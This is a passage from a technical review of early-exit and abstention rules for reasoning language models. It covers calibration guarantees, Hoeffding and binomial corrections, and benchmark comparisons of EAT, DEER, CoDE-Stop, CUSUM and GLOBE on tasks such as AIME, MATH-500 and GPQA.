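2. For each candidate threshold, the software works out where it would have stopped on each question and averages the losses.
3. It adds a correction of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where δ is the accepted chance that the true error rate exceeds the result.
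4. It keeps the thresholds for which this total is at most ε and picks the most efficient one. For the upper threshold, this is the one with the fewest steps after the first correct answer.

The correction comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how much a sample average can differ from the true average. Without the correction, a threshold could pass because the validation questions happened to suit it.

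Suppose a user tolerates an error rate of 20% and sets δ to 0.05. With 50 validation questions, the correction is 0.173, so a threshold passes only if it causes at most one error, and no threshold can meet a tolerance below 17.3%, even if it causes no errors. With 500 questions, the correction is 0.055, and a threshold can cause up to 72 errors, or 14.4%, and still pass.

Strictly, this correction is valid only for a single threshold fixed in advance. The software chooses among many, so a bad one is more likely to pass by luck. Dividing δ by the number of candidates would account for this, but with 100 candidates and 50 questions it would increase the correction from 0.173 to 0.276. The experiments used the smaller correction and checked the error rate on separate test questions.

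Hoeffding's inequality also requires more data than necessary when each loss is either 0 or 1. Dong and colleagues use the exact binomial probability instead. If a threshold lost 5% of all questions, the chance of no losses among 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A threshold that loses none of 59 questions therefore meets a 5% target with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would require 600 questions without a loss.

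With only 25 or 50 calibration questions, Dong and colleagues could not certify any early stopping at this target, so their procedure fell back to full reasoning. The choice of test matters even with more data. With 99 to 660 questions, switching to Hoeffding's inequality cut the average saving of their trained rule from 22.7% to 0.9%.

### Tests of the two thresholds

*Conformal Thinking* tested whether the procedure keeps errors within the tolerance, using Qwen3-8B on 1,011 AIME questions from 1983 to 2025. The researchers made 40 random splits, each with 50 questions for validation and the rest for testing. They tried EAT, answer confidence, a classifier on the model's internal activations and a plain token count. The error rate on the test questions often exceeded the tolerance without the correction, especially for false negatives, but stayed below it with the correction.

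EAT therefore works with this procedure, at least when the prefix includes the opening of the answer box. No single signal was the most efficient at every tolerance, so the procedure can also be used to choose among them.

Using only answer confidence, the researchers tested how many tokens the lower threshold saves. They pooled AIME and GPQA questions and drew sets with solvable-to-unsolvable ratios of 3:1, 1:1 and 1:3. They counted questions the software gave up on as wrong.

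In the 3:1 set, the upper threshold alone achieved most of the token saving. In the 1:1 and 1:3 sets, many traces never reached the upper threshold and ran to the token limit. Adding the lower threshold used fewer tokens with similar accuracy. Solvable questions mostly ended at the upper threshold and unsolvable ones at the lower. Adding a lower threshold might help EAT in the same way, since EAT and answer confidence performed about equally well for early stopping on MATH-500. But this test does not show whether it would restore EAT's saving on the unfiltered GPQA-Diamond.

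Other tests used several signals and validation questions that differed from the test questions. When the validation traces were shorter than the test traces, the procedure controlled false negatives less well. This makes sense because the lower threshold acts as a schedule for giving up, and a schedule suited to short traces makes the software give up too early on long ones. The upper threshold was less affected. When the validation and test questions came from different datasets, AIME and GPQA-Diamond, the corrected procedure still kept the error rate below the tolerance.

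Dong and colleagues found larger problems when they moved a trained stopping rule from one task to another. The rule's average loss exceeded the 5% target in 18 of 44 task pairs, and in 16 of those the new task had longer traces. With Qwen3-8B, a rule calibrated on the word problems of GSM8K lost 21.6% of the questions on MATH-500. Recalibrating on questions from the new task brought the average loss below 5% in every pair. The Hoeffding correction may explain some of the difference between the studies, because its wide margin can absorb part of a shift.

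An operator might not notice such a shift, because a model that is stopped early never produces the answer it would have given with full reasoning. Dong and colleagues recommend letting the model finish reasoning on a sample of questions with known answers, to measure how many correct answers early stopping loses.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee in *Conformal Thinking* is

P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

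where R is the average loss over all questions of the same kind, and the probability is over the random choice of validation questions. With ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of validation sets would lead to a threshold with an average loss of at most 10%.

We can't infer from this how likely any single answer is to be wrong. Suppose 90% of questions are easy, with an error rate of 2%, and the other 10% are hard, with an error rate of 80%. The average error rate is 9.8%, which meets the tolerance even though most answers to the hard questions are wrong.

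The guarantee also depends on assumptions, most importantly that future questions resemble the validation questions. Another is that the risk is monotone, meaning that a stricter threshold never increases the error rate. Questions whose accuracy falls with further reasoning violate this, because a stricter upper threshold makes the model stop later, when its answer is more likely to be wrong. The average risk can still be monotone if such questions are rare, but the researchers note that they can verify this only with large samples, where the correction matters least. Dong and colleagues avoid the monotonicity assumption by testing thresholds one at a time, from the most cautious to the least, until one fails.

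The researchers also choose the upper threshold before the lower one, assuming that the lower one won't invalidate the guarantee for the upper. It can if the software gives up on more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose the upper threshold alone gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If the lower threshold then removes 40 right answers and 2 wrong ones, wrong answers rise from 20% to 31% of those given. The researchers expect this only when the test questions differ drastically from the validation questions.

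### Withholding an answer after one trace

A different approach is to let the model answer and then decide whether to show the user the answer. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, do this with a single trace per question. They first train the model to answer within a token limit, rewarding it only for correct answers. If a trace reaches the limit, the software ends it and forces an answer.

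They then compute the surprise, −ln p, of every token in the answer and its explanation, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The score is the average surprise of the most surprising 10% of tokens. If the score is at or above a cutoff, the software withholds the answer.

Chen and Li set the cutoff by counting wrong answers on n calibration questions. For a tolerance of α, they compute (n + 1)α, round down, and subtract one to get the maximum number of wrong answers the cutoff may let through. With 300 questions and a tolerance of 6.5%, (n + 1)α is 19.6, so the maximum is 18. The expected rate of wrong answers shown to users is then at most 19/301, or 6.3%. With the same questions and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding correction alone would be 7.1%, which exceeds the tolerance, so no threshold would qualify.

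Part of this advantage comes from a weaker guarantee. Chen and Li bound the average error rate across possible calibration sets, while *Conformal Thinking* bounds the error rate for at least a share 1 − δ of them. An unlucky calibration set can therefore produce a cutoff that allows too many errors. In Chen and Li's tests, the measured error rate met the target in 28 of 36 settings.

The table shows how the cutoff changed Qwen3-8B's results on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, with the tolerance set at 6.5%. The figures are percentages of all questions.

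| Token limit | Right, all answers shown | Wrong, all answers shown | Right, with cutoff | Wrong, with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 29.3 | 30.3 | 16.7 | 5.8 |
| About 8,000 | 38.8 | 41.8 | 18.0 | 6.5 |

The cutoff removed more than four-fifths of the wrong answers, but also about half of the right ones. The cutoff also has to suit the task. With one calibrated on another set of mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 9.8% of the Omni-MATH questions incorrectly at the lower limit and 12.8% at the higher one.

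Withholding an answer saves no tokens, because the model has already finished the trace. The lower threshold in *Conformal Thinking* saves tokens by stopping the trace early, but this can happen when the model was about to solve the question.

A cutoff of this kind could also use EAT as its score, but EAT might not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. On Omni-MATH with the lower limit, the likelihood of the boxed answer alone had an AUROC of 0.628, versus 0.756 for the score based on the whole answer and explanation. EAT covers only the first token, so a cutoff based on it might have to withhold even more correct answers to reach the same error rate.

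## How the stopping rule compares with others in independent tests

Most other early-exit rules have the model write a short trial answer at several points in its reasoning and stop once that answer looks final. In the most direct comparison, EAT lost more accuracy than the best of these rules and saved fewer tokens. But the testers had designed one of the competing rules, and results for the same rule differ so much between studies that a rule's settings seem to matter at least as much as what it measures.

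### Four competing rules

The best known is DEER, short for Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning. When the model writes a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which often marks a change of approach, the software replaces the word with a prompt for the final answer. The model writes a trial answer of n tokens, and Yang and colleagues compute its confidence as

C = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

where m₁ is the highest next-token probability at the first token of the answer, m₂ the highest at the second, and so on. If C exceeds a fixed threshold, the software ends the reasoning. If not, it deletes the trial answer and the model carries on. One confident trial answer is enough to stop.

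Answer convergence stops reasoning once several trial answers in a row agree, without using probabilities. According to Dong and colleagues, the trial answer on mathematics benchmarks typically stops changing after about 60% of the reasoning steps. However, a model can repeat a wrong guess. Qwen3-32B did so in the problem about a person's age, and a rule that needed only two matching answers would have stopped at that guess. Dynasor, a related method, checks for agreement over a longer run of answers.

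Think-or-Not uses beam search to find likely answers and computes the entropy over them. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes a stopping rule of this kind, which ends reasoning when the average entropy falls below a threshold that depends on a parameter between 0 and 1.

CoDE-Stop, the rule that Hosseini and colleagues designed, can stop for either of two reasons. One is high confidence in a trial answer, measured much as in DEER, with a threshold that rises from 0.90 to 0.95 over the first two steps. The other is a running score of instability:

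D = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₖwₖ

Here vᵢ is 1 if step i counts as unstable and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is a weight. A step counts as unstable when 2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ is below 0.55, where cᵢ is the confidence at step i. This expression is what the confidence would be at the next step if it kept changing at the same rate. A fall from 0.80 to 0.65 gives 0.50, which counts as unstable, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.65 gives 0.80, which does not.

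The weight is 1 + ln(Tₖ / Tᵢ), where Tᵢ is the number of tokens written by step i and Tₖ is the number written so far. An unstable step counts as 1 when it happens, and one that happened at token 1,000 counts as 2.39 once the trace reaches token 4,000. When D reaches a limit, the software ends the reasoning and the model gives its best answer.

D never falls, so this part of CoDE-Stop works partly as a limit on length. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1, which removes the effect of length, almost eliminated the savings. The researchers also adjust the threshold for D to the typical number of steps in each set of questions. For Qwen3-4B, the threshold was 5.3 on AIME but only 0.9 on the word problems of GSM8K, so a single unstable step was enough to end the reasoning on GSM8K.

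### Results on four models

Hosseini and colleagues tested all of these rules except Dynasor on AIME 2024 and 2025, MATH-500, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. They generated roughly 1,000 traces per benchmark, including 15 for each AIME question, and applied every rule to the same traces. The table gives average accuracy over the four benchmarks (the two AIME years count as one) and the average number of tokens per trace, including those spent on readings and trial answers.

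| Rule | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Nemotron-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 78.4%, 8,344 | 83.3%, 7,532 | 66.0%, 7,514 | 73.2%, 5,729 |
| EAT | 73.6%, 6,777 | 78.5%, 6,293 | 62.5%, 6,824 | 70.5%, 5,417 |
| DEER | 77.4%, 6,294 | 79.6%, 4,684 | 64.2%, 6,292 | 72.0%, 4,830 |
| CoDE-Stop | 76.9%, 5,960 | 78.1%, 4,287 | 63.3%, 5,848 | 71.3%, 4,622 |
| Think-or-Not | 69.8%, 11,668 | – | 65.6%, 15,112 | 71.7%, 9,223 |
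| Answer convergence | 51.1%, 3,191 | 61.9%, 3,419 | 51.0%, 4,170 | 53.7%, 2,399 |

On average, DEER was more accurate than EAT and used fewer tokens on all four models. EAT saved 5–19% of the tokens and lost 2.7–4.8 percentage points of accuracy.

The methods can rank differently on a single benchmark. With Qwen3-14B on GPQA-Diamond, full reasoning scored 65.2%, EAT 58.3% and DEER 56.0%. EAT was more accurate than DEER here because it let the model reason for longer, using 6,533 tokens per trace compared with DEER's 3,799.

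Think-or-Not shortened the reasoning but used more tokens in total than full reasoning, because it runs a beam search at the end of every sentence. The researchers therefore did not test it on Qwen3-14B.

On Qwen3-4B, EAT's readings added 230 tokens of overhead per trace, while DEER's trial answers added 118. Each of DEER's checks uses more tokens than each of EAT's, but DEER makes one only when the model writes a word such as "Wait".

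### Why EAT lost accuracy in this test

Wang and colleagues found that EAT saves tokens "while maintaining accuracy", which seems to contradict these results. The findings differ partly because Wang's team ended all reasoning at 10,000 tokens and compared EAT with other fixed limits, whereas a trace in the later study could run to 32,000. On AIME, Qwen3-4B wrote more than 16,000 tokens on average, so an early exit could lose answers that the model would have found only after 10,000.

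A second experiment supports this. When Hosseini and colleagues lowered the limit to about 16,000 tokens, EAT's loss on AIME shrank from 7.4 points to 3.6 for Qwen3-4B, and from 9.9 to 4.8 for Qwen3-14B.

In the same experiment, EAT compared poorly with a fixed limit. Qwen3-4B scored 76.8% using 7,218 tokens with the lower limit and no stopping rule, and 73.6% using 6,777 tokens with EAT and the higher limit. For the distilled Llama model, the lower limit alone was more accurate than EAT and used fewer tokens. Wang and colleagues had found that EAT did better than a fixed limit, but they varied the threshold on the test questions, whereas Hosseini and colleagues chose one in advance, using 20 samples from AIME.

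| Variance threshold | Accuracy | Tokens per trace |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 20% | 2,037 |
| 10⁻³ | 55% | 9,425 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 70% | 10,441 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 70% | 11,381 |

The threshold of 10⁻⁵ was chosen using only 20 AIME samples. Each sample changes accuracy by 5 percentage points, and the best threshold for AIME may not suit other questions. It seems to have been too loose for MATH-500, where EAT and DEER used nearly the same number of tokens with Qwen3-4B, but EAT scored 89.0% and DEER 93.7%.

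On GSM8K, EAT had the opposite problem. It shortened the reasoning by only 9%, compared with 40% for DEER, probably because of its 25-reading warm-up. The overhead implies about one reading every 60 tokens, so the warm-up would cover some 1,500 tokens. Qwen3-4B needed only about 2,300 tokens for a whole GSM8K trace, which left little to cut. A shorter warm-up might have closed much of the gap with DEER, regardless of how good the readings were.

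Hosseini and colleagues also departed from the original method by decoding two tokens after the end-of-reasoning token, because this worked best on AIME. Their results are therefore not strictly for single-token entropy. Two tokens may have worked best because the first is often just a line break.

None of this suggests that the CoDE-Stop researchers weakened EAT on purpose, since they took its warm-up and smoothing from the original paper and gave it some tuning. But they tuned their own rule more closely, with a limit for each model that they scaled to each benchmark. Even so, CoDE-Stop did not clearly beat DEER. It used 4–8% fewer tokens on each model but was 0.5 to 1.5 points less accurate.

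### A second test with different tasks

*interwhen* reports results for its low-entropy version of EAT on mazes, questions about maps, arithmetic puzzles and programming. The researchers conclude that EAT often saves almost nothing. Their summary table supports this, but their full results are more favourable to EAT.

QwQ-32B got 56.1% of the programming tasks right with full reasoning. In the full results, EAT with an entropy threshold of 0.1 saved 49.0% of the tokens at the same accuracy, although the summary table lists no saving for EAT without a loss of accuracy. DEER's best saving without a loss was 27.2%. On the map questions with Phi-4-Reasoning, EAT with a threshold of 0.04 saved 40.7% of the tokens and was slightly more accurate than full reasoning, but the summary table lists a saving of 1.7%.

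EAT did much worse on mazes. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a threshold that saved 30.5% of the tokens lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 85.3%.

The good result on programming is surprising, since the first token carries little information about a whole program. But QwQ-32B still scored 54.5% when a looser threshold removed 63% of its tokens. Much of its reasoning on these tasks was apparently unnecessary, so a fixed token limit might have saved as much. *interwhen* doesn't test a fixed limit, and it uses the test questions themselves to choose the best threshold for each rule.

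### Stopping as the detection of a change

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* treats stopping as a problem from industrial quality control, that of detecting a change in a process from noisy measurements. Xu and colleagues computed the average entropy of a trial answer every 128 tokens. When they aligned 100 traces at the point where entropy fell most sharply, entropy was high at first, dropped abruptly and then stayed low. Accuracy was below 20% before the drop and above 60% after it.

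Their rule needs to know how common each entropy value is before and after the drop. They estimate this from 100 example traces. If f₀ is the distribution before the drop and f₁ the one after it, each new reading H adds to a running total S:

S = max(0, previous S + ln(f₁(H) / f₀(H)))

This is the CUSUM statistic, short for cumulative sum. The software stops the reasoning when S reaches a threshold h. Suppose a low reading is four times as likely after the drop as before it, and a high reading is a quarter as likely. Each low reading then adds 1.39 to S, and each high reading subtracts 1.39, but S never falls below zero. The table shows six readings with h = 4.

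| Reading | High | Low | High | Low | Low | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 4.16 |

An isolated low reading has no lasting effect, and the software stops only after three low readings in a row. Steady high entropy keeps S near zero, so this rule avoids a weakness of the variance rule, which can stop when entropy settles at a high value.

The researchers tested CUSUM on three models with AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. These are averages over all nine combinations:

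| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 64.3% | 13,814 |
| CUSUM | 63.1% | 12,413 |
| DEER | 59.8% | 12,558 |
| Dynasor | 58.7% | 12,608 |

CUSUM lost far less accuracy than the other two for about the same saving of 10%. The 11.1% in the paper's abstract matches the saving on Qwen3-14B alone. The saving is small because Xu and colleagues set h very high. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, h was 125. S rises by about 1.31 per reading after entropy drops, so it takes about 95 readings, or 12,000 tokens, to reach h. They chose this delay because accuracy keeps improving for a while after entropy falls.

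CUSUM's advantage over DEER came mostly from traces that returned to high entropy at least once after they first seemed settled. On AIME 2025, 63% of the traces from a distilled DeepSeek model did this. On those traces, full reasoning scored 55.6%, CUSUM 54.1% and DEER 41.0%.

Xu and colleagues mention EAT among the methods that stop too early at a brief dip in entropy, but the results they give for such methods cover only DEER and Dynasor. The criticism fits the version in *interwhen* better than the original, because in the original a sudden dip raises the variance, which delays the stop. The original could still stop too early if the model settled on a wrong answer for longer. One could also compute CUSUM from EAT readings, which would avoid generating trial answers, but Xu and colleagues do not test this.

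### Models released in 2026

*GLOBE* (Peng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested early exit on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 12B. Its own rule starts with trial answers, as in DEER. A separate model also turns each segment of the reasoning into a point on a sphere, with similar meanings close together. After the path through these points has reversed direction four times, the rule stops requesting trial answers. After eight reversals, it ends the reasoning if the latest point is still close to the first relative to the length of the path, a sign that the model is going in circles.

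None of the three early-exit rules used for comparison computes entropy just after the end-of-reasoning token. DEER averages probabilities over a trial answer. ThinkBrake and RCPD measure how likely the model is to end its reasoning next. ThinkBrake compares the probability of the end-of-reasoning token with that of the best alternative, and RCPD tracks that token's rank among the candidates.

| Rule | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma 4 12B |
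|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 76.7%, 356 | 75.2%, 287 |
| Full reasoning | 82.4%, 3,141 | 77.7%, 1,386 |
| DEER | 81.1%, 2,295 | 75.2%, 1,056 |
| ThinkBrake | 81.1%, 2,477 | 77.1%, 1,272 |
| RCPD | 78.4%, 791 | 77.2%, 1,237 |
| GLOBE | 83.1%, 931 | 78.1%, 813 |

The figures are average scores and output tokens over five tasks. These tasks are a weak test of early exit, because reasoning barely helps on some of them. On GSM8K, the Qwen model scored 96.3% without reasoning and 96.7% with it. Reasoning greatly helped both models only on the task that required an agent to store and retrieve memories. Peng and colleagues also chose GLOBE's thresholds using one of the five tasks, though GLOBE's token saving is similar when that task is excluded.

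The evidence on EAT itself with 2026 models comes mainly from Oh and Lee's tests on agents, where its results were mixed.

### Signal, rule or settings

Two methods can perform differently because of the signal they measure, the rule that turns it into a decision, or the settings. The best evidence about the signal is the MATH-500 test by Wang and colleagues, in which the entropy of one token worked about as well for early stopping as the likelihood of a five-token answer. DEER's confidence score is similar to that likelihood, so DEER's lead of almost five points over EAT on MATH-500 in the later study is more likely to come from the rule or the settings than from the signal.

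The signal matters more for rules based on agreement. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tested Certaindex, the method behind Dynasor, and found that its default setting lost 56–70 percentage points of accuracy. The most cautious released setting still lost 31.6 points on the development questions. *interwhen* also stops when answers agree, but counts only answers the model states unprompted in its reasoning. With the best setting for each task, this saved tokens in every combination of model and task without lowering accuracy. The model may repeat a forced answer that is only a guess, but if it keeps returning to an answer on its own, that answer has probably survived some checking.

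Settings can change the result even when the signal and rule stay the same. In its final version, the DEER paper reports gains in accuracy of 0.3% to 5.0% and reasoning 19.1% to 80.1% shorter, Yang and colleagues' averages across 11 models. Other researchers got very different results with one model, Qwen3-8B:

- In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, DEER raised accuracy by 0.8 points over three benchmarks.
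- Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Thinking Enough?*, found a fall from 81.9% to 79.3% over five.
- *NEAT* (2026) reports a fall from 61.1% to 45.6% on AIME 2024.

Settings can't explain the whole range, because the questions also differ and AIME is the hardest of these sets. But *LYNX* (2025) notes that DEER and Think-or-Not both need thresholds tuned by hand for each model and temperature. EAT has the same problem, since it jumps from 55% to 70% between two neighbouring thresholds on AIME.

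Generating fewer tokens doesn't always save time. Xiang and colleagues found that DEER shortened the output on MATH-500 from 4,480 tokens to 2,601 but increased the time per question from 3.1 seconds to 4.2. Xu and colleagues measured a small reduction in time instead, so the delay depends on how the software handles trial answers. EAT should be faster than DEER because it doesn't have to generate an answer at each check, but none of these studies timed the two against each other.
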